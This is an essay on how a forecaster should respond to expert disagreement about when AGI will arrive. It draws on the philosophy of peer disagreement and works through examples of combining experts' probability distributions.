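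Kelly holds what he calls the Total Evidence View, that what a person should believe depends on all her evidence, including both the original evidence and her peers' judgments of it. On this view, people can't always ignore their peers. He describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a well-known conjecture and shows it to her colleagues, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, even though the proof is valid.

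In a disagreement, the person who is wrong can follow Kelly's advice as confidently as the person who is right, because both usually believe they have read the evidence correctly. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she herself has taken a drug that makes 99% of people botch such calculations. She may be in the other 1% and have the dose right, but she can't tell on her own, so she has to get someone to check it. A peer's disagreement is also evidence, though weaker, that you have made a mistake you can't detect on your own.

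If a researcher gives a probability of 0.8 and a peer gives 0.2, at least one of them has probably made an error large enough to find. Finding it would be more useful than settling on 0.5, so averaging shouldn't replace a second look at the evidence. But if they search together and can't find the error, the researcher's confidence in her own estimate is a poor reason to favor it.

Kelly also accepts that averaging is sensible for someone who knows only the two opinions. The official on the phone is close to this position because he can't assess arguments about automated research. If two equally qualified people tell him 0.8 and 0.2, he should probably use a probability near 0.5. The researcher has read the arguments and may reasonably reach a different estimate.

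You may not need to revise your estimate if it differs only slightly from another expert's. Kelly suspects that one body of evidence can support a range of reasonable opinions, so a person who assigns a probability of 0.70 and a peer who assigns slightly less could both keep their estimates. Christensen is inclined to think that there is only one best response to any body of evidence. He adds that even if there is a range, two opinions that are far enough apart are unlikely both to fall within it. For AI timelines, a range would have to be very wide to include both "next year" and "the 2050s".

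Peers also disagree about how much to defer to peers, and the researcher can't settle that question by splitting the difference between Elga and Kelly. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that conciliatory views can give incoherent advice when applied to disputes about disagreement. He proposes exempting those disputes and conciliating about the rest. The researcher therefore has to rely on her own judgment to decide how much to defer.

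### Two experts and two ways of combining them

Suppose the researcher gives two experts equal weight. Both have forecast when AI will match top human experts at nearly all mental work, using the same four periods. The numbers are invented, and the two forecasts are closer together than those of her colleagues.

| Arrival | Expert A | Expert B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2028 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
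| 2029–2032 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2033–2040 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.225 |
| After 2040, or never | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

She averages the forecasts by adding the two probabilities in each row and halving the result. The averages in the first two rows sum to 0.50, so the combined median is the end of 2032.

Averaging the median dates instead would be a mistake. A's median is the end of 2028, and B's is around August 2039 if we spread B's probability evenly within each period. The midpoint is in the spring of 2034, more than a year later than the median of the combined forecast. If B had given "never" more than half the probability, B would have no median date to average, but we could still combine the distributions.

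Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For arrival by the end of 2028, A's odds are 0.50/0.50, or 1, and B's are 0.10/0.90, or 1/9. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1/3. This corresponds to a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.30 from averaging the probabilities. Here are both rules applied to the running totals.

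| Milestone reached | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2028 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| By end of 2032 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By end of 2040 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.77 |

The two rules give the same median in this case, but the odds rule produces a narrower forecast. It assigns a probability of 0.52 to the years from 2029 to 2040, compared with 0.425 for averaging, and it assigns less than averaging does to the early and late extremes.

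Averaging makes sense if the researcher thinks one of the experts has roughly the right picture of how AI will develop but can't tell which. Each of 0.50 and 0.10 then has a one-half chance of being the right number, which gives an average of 0.30. Averages also stay consistent however she divides up the future, unlike the results of the odds rule. Applied to the four periods separately, the odds rule gives 0.25, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23, which sum to about 0.89 instead of 1. She then has to either apply the rule to running totals or rescale the results, and the two methods give different numbers.

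The rules also treat very confident people differently. If B gave only 0.001 for arrival by the end of 2028, the average would be 0.25, but the odds rule would give 0.03. If B gave zero, the odds rule would give zero whatever A thought. That is reasonable when B has earned such confidence, like an engineer who knows that a plant can't open before 2030. Nobody has a track record that would justify thousand-to-one odds about AGI, so here the odds rule gives a lot of weight to whoever is most overconfident.

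Suppose A and B agree that some finding is three times as likely if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028 as if it won't. Each multiplies the odds by three, so A moves from 0.50 to 0.75 and B from 0.10 to 0.25, and their average is 0.50. If the researcher averages first and then updates, she gets 0.56. The odds rule has an advantage here because it gives her 0.50 in either order. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (Wilson 2010) raises a problem of this kind for Elga's account, arguing that the result can depend on whether a person allows for disagreement before or after taking in other evidence.

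The results differ because averaging first and then updating in effect raises A's weight from one half to five eighths, while averaging the updated forecasts keeps the weights equal, as though both experts had predicted the finding equally well. A deserves more weight after the finding because A had given it a higher probability than B had.

Neither rule works well for people who have different evidence. If two forecasters start at 0.50 and each finds separate evidence that justifies 0.70, their combined evidence justifies about 0.84, but both rules would leave them at 0.70. This problem may arise when an outsider combines her own findings with those of a company insider, but mostly doesn't among experts who have all read the same papers.

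For timelines, averaging seems the better default, because experts differ mainly in how they think AI will develop and some of them are probably overconfident. The odds version is quick to compute as a check. For the three running totals in the table, the rules differ by at most five percentage points, while leaving out A or B would move the 2028 figure by twenty points.

### Whether lasting disagreement calls for a broad distribution

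In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. He thinks the correct response to continued expert disagreement is a distribution that spreads probability over a wide span of years. To hold a narrow one, a person has to think it very unlikely that some of her peers see things more clearly than she does, yet among peers that happens half the time. Many of those peers also come from other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well.

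Ord adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also compared forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made in 2023 for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a good deal, and Ord suggests that mixing the three would be a reasonable approach. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

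This second reason holds even if conciliationism is false. If the person best known for expecting AGI soon gives a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 25 years, then someone with a narrow distribution is more certain than whichever expert she prefers. The first reason requires treating the experts as peers, so it faces the same difficulties as that assumption.

A researcher who keeps a broad distribution because experts disagree can end up ignoring good arguments. Suppose someone shows her a strong new reason to think that automated research will compound, and she replies that experts still disagree and leaves her distribution unchanged. If every expert did this, no argument could change any of their minds, because each would be waiting for the others to change first. Kelly's complaint applies to her, because she would be responding only to what people think and never to why they think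 it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came out after Ord's essay, and a person who kept the same broad distribution before and after that estimate would need a better reason than the continuing disagreement.

Ord's argument doesn't commit him to that, because a broad distribution can still respond to evidence. In the two-expert example, evidence with a ratio of three to one raised the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 0.30 to at least 0.50. If the researcher's forecast doesn't move at all on evidence like that, she is being stubborn, however broad her distribution is.

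A broad mixture also depends on whose forecasts it includes. Adding someone who expects AGI in 2150 lengthens the tail, whether or not that person has good arguments. Fame or disagreement alone is a poor reason to include someone. The researcher should ask Elga's question about each candidate: before looking at this forecast, how often would she have expected this person to be right? Ord's three experts would probably pass, but the most outspoken people on each side might not.

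When experts disagree, it is reasonable for a forecaster to start with a broad distribution. She can justify narrowing it if she has looked hard for the source of the disagreement and found a specific mistake, but not just because the other side's conclusion looks wrong to her.

### Why to write down your own estimate first

Even if the researcher is going to average other people's forecasts, she has reason to work out her own. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, has an example that shows why. Five people form a team to solve logic problems, each with two possible answers. They work alone for a minute and then vote one by one, and the team submits the majority's answer. Vi is right 90% of the time, the other four are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

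The team is right 90% of the time if everyone copies Vi, and about 93% of the time if everyone votes for the answer they reached alone. When Vi is right, the team needs at least two of the other four to be right as well, which happens about 95% of the time. When Vi is wrong, it needs at least three of them, which happens about 74% of the time. The total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.74, or about 0.93.

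Suppose a member got one of the two answers and Vi has just voted for the other. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the member's own answer now has only a 25% chance of being right. She should still vote for it, even though she should bet on Vi's if she were betting her own money.

The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If four members all repeat the answer of one person who is right 75% of the time, they outvote Vi whenever they disagree with her. The team is then right only 75% of the time, which is worse than copying Vi. Forecasters don't usually vote, but averaging has the same weakness, because it can cancel only the errors that people make separately.

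Barnett proposes that philosophers form their views by setting aside whether their colleagues agree, much as a juror sets aside evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible. In his example, Pat finds the arguments for physicalism (the view that everything is physical) convincing, but most of her colleagues come to reject it. If she had to bet, she should bet with them, but she can still call herself a physicalist because that is the view she reaches when she sets their opinions aside. Barnett prefers this account to Sanford Goldberg's, which treats philosophical views as speculation, and he thinks his account may extend to other fields where people look for the truth together.

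Pat's case extends quite well to forecasting. A researcher's own estimate, which she reaches from the arguments and data alone, is like Pat's physicalism. The all-things-considered forecast she would act on is like Pat's bet. The two forecasts can differ a lot without being inconsistent.

Whether to use your own estimate or one that also takes account of other experts' views depends on the occasion. Barnett describes Holly, one of fifty doctors who both treat and research an illness. Forty-five think drug X works better, while Holly and four others favour drug Y. In past disputes the larger group was right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X, but it may make sense for her to study Y, since the profession learns more if some members investigate the less popular drug. Similarly, an expert who favours a policy that most other experts think harmful should veto it if he is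 governor and the decision is his alone. On an advisory committee he should argue for it, because the others can then find a flaw in his reasoning or learn that it is sound.

In a workshop with other forecasters, the researcher should give her own estimate and defend it. If she shared only her all-things-considered forecast, the group would miss what only she could contribute. When the official asks what to plan for, she should lead with the all-things-considered forecast.

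A forecaster who sets aside disagreement should still take account of other signs that she is fallible. Barnett thinks that a philosopher who knows she overrates elegant theories should correct for it, even in her own view. Similarly, a forecaster whose last five predictions were all too early should correct her own estimate. Such corrections make each person more accurate but still leave people with different views, whereas if everyone deferred to everyone else, they would all give roughly the same forecast.

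People can't easily set aside opinions they have already absorbed. Elga observes that you can say what you think of a celebrity apart from the tabloids only if you can separate what you learned from the tabloids from everything else you know. A forecaster who has spent years among people who say "2030" may no longer have a separate estimate. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland listed his past median dates for AGI with his reasons for changing them. Between January and the middle of 2024, his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He had forgotten why, but thought it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. Without a record made at the time, it is hard even for him to tell whether he adjusted sensibly to well-informed peers or just picked up the opinion around him.

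The researcher should write down her own estimate, with the date and her main reasons, before she asks anyone else for theirs. If she has already heard other people's estimates, she can still build her own from the data, but she should admit that it probably isn't fully independent.

### Saying whose estimate it is

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that only a small fraction of people who report timelines had formed independent impressions. People might be treating each other's views as new evidence when nearly all of those views came from the same ten or so people.

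Suppose two more people join A and B in the two-expert example, and both simply adopt A's forecast. The average for arrival by the end of 2028 rises from 0.30 to 0.40, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Elga accepts that if 99 peers reach the same answer independently, they should far outweigh your own opinion. But if 98 of them got it from the 99th, you have heard only one opinion, even though their agreement makes it feel better established.

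Clarke recommends telling people whom you defer to and how, and asking the same of anyone who gives you a date. In one of his examples, someone says she put her own numbers into somebody else's model after half an hour's thought and got a median of 2030, but hasn't studied the model enough to know whether she accepts its assumptions. In another, someone says they have no independent view and don't know whom to trust. Both statements are more useful than a bare "2040" because listeners can tell how much new information each contains. Explaining whom they defer to also makes people check whether they have a good reason for deferring to that person.

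Clarke followed this up with a survey, reported in *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023). In October 2022, they asked users of two online forums where people discuss AI risk to name the three sources they deferred to most, and 91 answered. The two most common answers were the respondent's own thinking and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone else.

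Clarke and McCaffary put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a single cluster, together with Cotra's forecasting model, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. A person who consulted all three therefore heard fewer than three independent opinions. This fits Clarke's suspicion that a few people supplied much of what the community believed. But many respondents said they relied on their own thinking, which he might not have expected. Some of them may have overstated how much they did, since it is hard to say how closely a person must examine an argument before the conclusion counts as their own.

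The survey is weak evidence about late 2026. Anyone on the forums could answer, the questions recorded an order of preference without weights, and people have surely changed whom they follow in four years. The researcher can run a small version herself. If five colleagues give her dates and three of those dates trace back to the AI Futures Project, she has at most three independent sources and should weight the dates accordingly.

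People can defer to models as well as to other people, even models they built themselves. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published its model's outputs beside the modelers' own all-things-considered forecasts, which adjusted for what the model might have got wrong. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, his median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model made progress between these two milestones too slow because it left out automated research on hardware and automation of the wider economy. These forecasts are now out of date, but the practice of publishing a model's outputs beside adjusted personal forecasts is still worth copying.

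Lifland's two adjustments point in opposite directions, so readers couldn't have guessed them from knowing whether he is cautious or bold. A reader who thinks that automating hardware research will take decades can undo the second adjustment and keep the first. If he had published only his adjusted date of January 2035, readers might have blamed or credited the model for a date that depended on his own judgment.

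Lifland was correcting mainly for gaps in the model, but the same practice helps when the adjustment is for other people's opinions. Suppose A accepts B as a peer and publishes only her all-things-considered figure of 0.30 for arrival by the end of 2028. A reader who doesn't know that this figure already gives B's opinion half the weight averages it with B's 0.10 and gets 0.20, which counts B's opinion three times as much as A's. If A reports that her estimate from the arguments alone is 0.50, and that she moved to 0.30 out of respect for B, the reader can use the 0.50 and count each opinion once. If the researcher has no estimate of her own, she can still give the official the 0.30, provided she tells him that it is the average of two experts' estimates and that she hasn't checked their arguments.

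## Whether to believe a date, speculate about it or suspend judgment

The researcher's all-things-considered forecast, the average of two experts' distributions, gives a probability of 0.725 that AI will match top human experts by the end of 2040. She still has to decide whether to believe this claim and plan accordingly, hold it more loosely as a good guess, or take no view. Philosophers who think that disagreement should make people give up many of their beliefs have had to work out what attitude can replace belief, and their answers apply quite well to forecasts.

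### Goldberg's case against belief

In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg discusses disputes between peers that are harder to settle than one over shares of a restaurant bill, which a calculator can resolve. He calls such a disagreement systematic when it is non-local, widespread and entrenched. It is non-local if the disputed claim is part of a much wider disagreement about many related matters. It is widespread if at least two of the positions have, or could attract, a substantial and dedicated following. It is entrenched if it has lasted for some time while both sides kept answering challenges and responding to the evidence.

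Goldberg argues that anyone who believes a claim in the face of such a disagreement has a defeater for that belief. A defeater is a consideration that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. It may be something the person accepts or something she ought to accept, given her evidence. Unless another consideration rebuts the defeater, the belief is neither justified nor knowledge. So nobody has knowledge or justified belief about a matter of systematic disagreement.

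An example shows why the disagreement is a defeater. Jones is a philosopher who defends one side of an old dispute, and she thinks her arguments are stronger than her opponents'. But she knows that people as clever, well read and eager to catch their own mistakes as she is have weighed the same arguments differently. She also knows that whichever side is wrong has failed to notice it for as long as the dispute has lasted. This is evidence that the truth is hard to see, even for people like her, so she shouldn't be especially confident that she has seen it.

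In *Reliabilism in Philosophy*, Goldberg (2009) set out three claims that each look defensible but can't all be true: justified beliefs must come from a reliable process, his beliefs on contested philosophical matters don't, and some of those beliefs are justified. He resisted the sceptical conclusion that none of them are justified, but accepted it a few years later. He now distinguishes a strong version, that no belief on such a matter is justified, from a weak one, that it is unreasonable to think any such belief justified. The weak version is enough to rule out reasonable belief if we accept his principle that you can't reasonably hold a belief that you can't reasonably think justified.

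The argument works only if the people on the other side are peers. If experts split evenly on a question, at least half of them are wrong, but it doesn't follow that each of them is probably unreliable. Grundmann, in *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism Cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, gives the example of a basketball team that scores on half its shots. Some of its players may be far better than that and others far worse. Experts who disagree may likewise be using methods of very different quality, so you can't tell from the group's average how good your own method is.

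Grundmann also denies that you must suspend judgment whenever you have no reason to think you're a better judge than the person who contradicts you. In his example, a stranger at a public lecture stands up, says the speaker's thesis is false, and leaves. The speaker knows nothing about the stranger, but it would be absurd for her to give up her view. Likewise, the researcher shouldn't give up a belief because of an anonymous forum post that says "2090", but this reasoning doesn't extend to disagreement with a peer.

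### Whether AI timelines have the three marks

Disagreement about dates seems to be part of a wider dispute. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the experts, 42% agreed with that statement, and the experts' answers to it correlated strongly with their other answers. On a five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.18 and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also much more willing to accept that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI.

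Only one in ten of the people Field invited replied, and about ten of those were safety researchers. The statement also combines a claim about dates with a claim about what deserves worry, and the answers are now almost two years old. Still, the pattern resembles the one Goldberg describes, in which a person's opinion on one question predicts her opinions on many others. That pattern is less apparent with Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree mainly about one step.

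The dispute is widespread, since early and late dates both have committed followers. Some of these followers took their dates from others, but Goldberg's definition of "widespread" requires only a dedicated following.

There is also decent evidence that the dispute is entrenched. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes what leading optimists and pessimists about AI risk said on Lex Fridman's podcast. It also describes an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months in structured discussion and hardly converged. Both studies suggest that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and much less over values. But both studies are about risk, and people who agree on a date can still disagree about the danger.

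The Forecasting Research Institute has a more direct measure of how much forecasters change their minds. In 2025 it asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8, and repeated the question nine months later. Of the participants who answered both times, 74% gave a second forecast within one point of their first. But one point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so some of the 74% may have changed their minds a good deal.

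Forecasters do change their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project moved to later dates during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved to earlier ones in 2026. These changes are consistent with entrenchment, which for Goldberg requires both sides to respond to evidence. The dispute would stop being entrenched if the sides moved closer together, but so far they mostly haven't.

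The comparison with philosophy is weakest on how long the disagreement has lasted. Jones can look back on centuries in which able people failed to find their errors. Detailed argument about AGI dates is much younger, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is a month old. A shorter history of disagreement is weaker evidence that nobody can see the truth, so the defeater is weaker too. I think it still has some force, because the researcher can explain no better than Jones why her equally careful colleague reached a different conclusion.

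### What changes when events will settle the question

People will be able to tell at the end of 2028 whether AI has matched top human experts, provided they can agree on what counts as a match, whereas no event will ever show whether abstract objects exist.

Knowing that a question will eventually be answered doesn't by itself make it reasonable to believe an answer now. Grundmann imagines two equally good election forecasters who use different but equally representative samples after a close vote. One predicts that X will win narrowly and the other predicts Y. The count will show which of them was right, but both should suspend judgment when they learn of the disagreement, because what they should believe depends on the evidence they have now.

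But past events can show who is a peer. Grundmann argues that in philosophy the usual signs, such as intelligence, training and reputation, don't reveal who is reliable. Chess players can be alike on most of these signs yet have very different ratings. He thinks reputation is a better guide in the sciences, where it reflects how reliably people forecast.

AI forecasters' track records are easier to check than philosophers' but harder to check than chess players'. In its April–May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone who had answered "two hours" was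 already wrong. If a forecaster repeatedly missed like this, that would be a good reason to stop treating her as a peer on the next question of that kind, but a weaker reason to discount her views about 2040.

The forecast also changes as dates pass. Suppose 2028 ends without the milestone. The researcher removes the first period from her average and rescales the others, which lowers the probability of arrival by the end of 2032 from 0.50 to 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. The probability of arrival by the end of 2040 falls from 0.725 to about 0.61. The same calculation raises Expert B's weight in the average from one half to about 0.64, because B had given a probability of 0.90 that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2028, and A had given only 0.50. Waiting provides no comparable evidence when two philosophers disagree about abstract objects.

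### Whether the scepticism undermines itself

Philosophers disagree about whether disagreement makes a belief unjustified, and their dispute seems to have all three marks. So if Goldberg's view is correct, nobody can justifiably believe it.

Goldberg credits this objection to Baron Reed and Nick Leonard and answers it only in a footnote. He grants that his claim might be true without anyone knowing it or justifiably believing it. He remarks that this is useful to Pyrrhonian sceptics, who follow an ancient tradition of suspending judgment even about scepticism, but he doesn't develop the idea. He accepts the consequence more than he rebuts the objection, although his theory does let him go on defending a thesis that he can't justifiably believe.

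Elga proposed exempting basic principles about how to form beliefs, which would let the sceptic keep the principle about disagreement. Grundmann thinks that even then the sceptic would have to show that philosophers who disagree are peers, and that only their track records could show it. Scoring those records requires knowing which philosophical answers were correct, and the sceptic says hardly anyone has justified beliefs about that.

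A sceptic about AI dates can partly avoid this circle. She can score forecasters on questions that events have already settled, and doing so doesn't require any contested opinion about AGI. She is also sceptical only about dates, not about philosophy, so her conclusion doesn't undermine her own premises.

She would still be relying on a disputed philosophical argument, but she may not need to believe it. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that systematic disagreement makes belief in a date unjustified. She is then in no position to think that her own belief in a date is justified, and by Goldberg's principle that is enough to make the belief unreasonable. Someone who rejects the principle can reject this conclusion too. For everyone else, thinking that Goldberg's argument is probably right has nearly the same effect as being convinced by it.

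### Speculating about a date

If Jones shouldn't believe her view, she needs some other attitude to it, and Goldberg proposes speculation. A person who speculates that something is true thinks it more likely than not, but also thinks the total evidence falls short of warranting outright belief. Goldberg is sympathetic to reading this as a credence above 0.5 but below whatever level belief requires, though he doesn't argue for that reading.

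The researcher's average gives a probability of 0.725 that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2040, so she can speculate that it will. The probability that it will arrive by the end of 2032 is exactly 0.50, so she can't speculate that it will or that it won't. The probability that it won't arrive by the end of 2028 is 0.70, so she can speculate that it won't.

She has to be careful about combining these speculations, because two claims can each be more likely than not while their combination is less likely than not. She speculates that the date is after 2028 and also that it is no later than 2040, but the average gives a probability of only 0.425 to the years from 2029 to 2040. A list of her speculations therefore can't replace the distribution.

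It is also unclear where speculation ends and belief begins. Barnett uses 0.75 as an illustrative threshold for belief. By that threshold, someone who solves 74% of hard maths problems doesn't quite believe her own answers, and the researcher's 0.725 for 2040 isn't belief either. But when she combined the same two experts by the geometric mean of their odds, she got 0.77, which would count as belief. Nobody should change from speculating to believing because of a choice between averaging rules. Goldberg's verbal criterion, whether the evidence entitles the researcher to treat the matter as closed, is a better guide here. She isn't entitled to treat it as closed when there is about a one in four chance that the milestone comes after 2040 or never.

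Goldberg thinks speculation also explains how two people can disagree reasonably even if any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence. If one is at 0.55 and the other at 0.45, either could easily have misjudged which side of 0.5 the evidence supports. This explanation covers fewer disputes about AI than one might hope. A and B assign probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 to arrival by 2032, and a small misreading of the evidence wouldn't explain a gap that large.

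### When the likeliest answer depends on the options

Goldberg's definition works best when there are two sides. Barnett imagines a moral philosopher choosing among three theories, who gives her favourite a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. It seems natural to count her as a supporter of her favourite, but under Goldberg's definition she can't speculate that it is true, because she thinks it is more likely false. If the three theories are equally popular among her peers, a strict conciliationist would tell her to move her probabilities toward one third each, and then nobody could speculate in favour of any of them.

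In Barnett's repaired version, a person speculates in favour of whichever option in a given set she finds most likely, while granting that the evidence doesn't warrant belief. He notices a flaw in this, which is that the result depends on how the options are divided. A theory with a probability of 0.4 can be the most likely of several, but it is no longer the most likely if the alternatives are grouped into one option with a probability of 0.6. Barnett doesn't pursue this because he has a more basic objection to speculation, which is that a person can sensibly hold a view she considers less likely than its rival if she reached it by setting her colleagues' opinions aside.

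The flaw is serious for forecasters because time doesn't come already divided into options. The researcher can divide the average into options in at least three ways.

| How she divides the future | Probabilities | Likeliest option |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028; 2029–2032; 2033–2040; after 2040 or never | 0.30; 0.20; 0.225; 0.275 | By 2028 |
| By 2028; 2029–2032; after 2032 or never | 0.30; 0.20; 0.50 | After 2032 or never |
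| By 2032; 2033–2040; after 2040 or never | 0.50; 0.225; 0.275 | By 2032 |

Her opinion about AI is the same in every row. With four periods, she appears to expect the milestone within about two years. Merging the last two periods makes her look like a sceptic, and merging the first two makes her look like an optimist again.

Comparing periods of equal length is better, since no period can then be the most likely merely because it is longer. But the result still depends on the length chosen. In the year-by-year distribution at the start of this report, the most likely year was 2029, with 13%. If we group the same numbers by decade, 2027–2029 gets 28% and the 2030s get about 49%. So the most likely year is in the 2020s even though the most likely decade is the 2030s. "Never" has no length, so it can't be compared fairly with a year.

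Anyone who names a most likely year should therefore call it the most likely single year and give its probability. "2029, at 13%" is hard to misread, but "probably 2029" is false because 13% is less than half. A claim with a deadline, such as "by the end of 2040", is safer to speculate about because its probability doesn't depend on how we divide the remaining years.

### Suspecting, hypothesising and suspending judgment

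Carter, in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, reaches a position close to Goldberg's by considering the risks of different attitudes. We want to have true opinions and avoid false ones, but these aims conflict. Someone who is certain of a claim has put nearly all the weight on avoiding error, while someone who believes it has put more weight on possibly being right, and someone who merely suspects it has put more still.

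Carter gives the example of a multiple-choice exam where, on every question, you have ruled out one or two of the four answers and lean slightly toward one of the rest. You can reasonably suspect that each answer you chose is right, but it would be rash to believe it. The two attitudes also differ in how surprised you are to be wrong. If the answer turns out to be C, someone who believed it was B is surprised, but someone who only suspected it was B usually isn't.

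In Carter's view, people should retreat from belief to suspicion when experts split roughly evenly on a question central to their subject. A dispute over a minor question, such as whether Shackleton's crew ate more seals or more penguins, wouldn't disturb what we believe about Antarctic exploration. The date of AGI is central to AI forecasting, but whether experts split evenly depends on which date we ask about. Half of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put their median at 2050 or earlier, on the assumption that AGI comes this century, so they split about evenly on 2050 but would split unevenly on 2028.

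Barnett's difficulty also arises in the exam. If three answers remain and you lean slightly toward B, you might give B a probability of 0.36 and the others 0.32 each. Carter says you may suspect B, but also that a person in this position has evidence favouring the answer over its denial. Here the denial of B has probability 0.64. The two descriptions agree only when two options are left. A researcher who says "I suspect 2029" should expect to be misunderstood in the same way as one who calls it the most likely year.

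Palmira (2019) argues in *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement* that peers who discover a disagreement ought to re-open the question by checking their evidence and reasoning and looking for anything they missed. Meanwhile, they should not keep their old opinions. They may either suspend judgment or adopt what Palmira calls a hypothesis, which means leaning toward one answer as the most promising while treating the question as open.

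A hypothesis is more than a supposition, since people can suppose something they think false in order to refute it. It also differs from a credence. If your evidence gives a 70% chance that Alice will have cheese for lunch, you can be 0.7 confident of it and give the matter no further thought, whereas a person with a hypothesis is still investigating it. Under Palmira's rule, a hypothesis is permissible when holding it helps you make reliable progress in finding out whether it is true, and the rule includes no condition about probability.

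This approach suits a forecaster doing her own research. If the researcher leans toward arrival by 2040 because she expects automated research to compound, she can treat that as a hypothesis, work out what it implies for the end of 2027, and then check whether that happens. The approach is less useful to the official, who wants to know how likely the date is, not whether it is worth investigating.

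A person can suspend judgment about a question and still be interested in it. Palmira borrows the philosopher Jane Friedman's account, on which a person who suspends judgment is neutral about a question that she is still trying to answer. Carter compares two claims that deserve neutrality for different reasons. The claim that there is an even number of spiders in the room is about as likely to be true as false, while Carter has no idea how to assess the claim that some golfer somewhere has hit a hole-in-one within the past five minutes.

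The researcher's 0.50 for "by the end of 2032" is closer to the golfer case, though it looks like the spiders case. She got it by averaging 0.75 and 0.25, and neither expert thinks the odds are even. Suspending judgment is the right response, but she shouldn't describe it as though she had found good evidence that the odds are even.

When she leans one way, suspecting or speculating is more useful in practice than plain neutrality. Carter points out that a person who must act on either a claim or its denial, and who has slight evidence for the claim, would be irrational to flip a coin. If an adviser must plan for arrival either before or after the end of 2040, and guessing wrong would be equally bad either way, then a probability of 0.725 is a good reason to choose "before".

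### Whether probabilities make belief unnecessary

A Bayesian, who treats opinions as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, may find all of this pointless. On this view, the researcher's probability for 2040 is 0.725, and calling it speculation adds nothing and loses information, because 0.51 and 0.74 get the same label. Anyone weighing benefits against drawbacks needs the number.

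Carter replies that talk of credences distracts from the problem. If someone learns that disagreement may oblige her to give up most of her interesting beliefs, it won't comfort her to hear that she still has credences, because a credence of 0.6 that something is true doesn't represent the world as being that way. This objection seems stronger for religion and politics, where people build their identities on their beliefs, than for forecasting, where people can be happy without believing that any particular date is right.

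Barnett's more relevant point here is that the considerations that rule out believing a contested view also rule out high confidence in it. If Expert A takes B as a peer, she can't defend her 0.90 for 2040 by saying that it was only a probability, because she and B still disagree when they state their views as credences.

The Bayesian is right that the official should get numbers. But a single number doesn't show whether the forecaster is still investigating or how much evidence supports the forecast. In mid-2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had shortened only slightly, but that they felt somewhat more confident in them because their modelling and evidence had improved. Someone who saw only the dates would have missed most of that update.

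### Holding a range of probabilities

The researcher may also have no single number to give. Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* describes a friend who thinks for a moment and puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. The answer is silly because nobody's evidence about the weather supports eight digits. The same problem applies to AGI forecasts, where the evidence may not support even one digit.

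DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that people can reasonably refuse to settle on one number. Suppose the researcher can't decide whether her median should be 2032 or 2036, because she has reasons for each and no good way to weigh them. She can then hold a set of distributions, one for every weighing she can't rule out, and count one outcome as at least as likely as another only if that holds under every distribution in the set. Even a very broad single distribution gives exactly one probability for arrival by 2032, while the probabilities in a set may range from 0.25 to 0.75.

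The best objection is that good forecasters give exact probabilities about world politics and do much better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this but thinks it supports precision only up to a point, and only where people have shown that they can achieve it. Nobody has shown this for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so intuition may not be able to distinguish a median of 2032 from one of 2036, though it is probably good enough to reject 2150.

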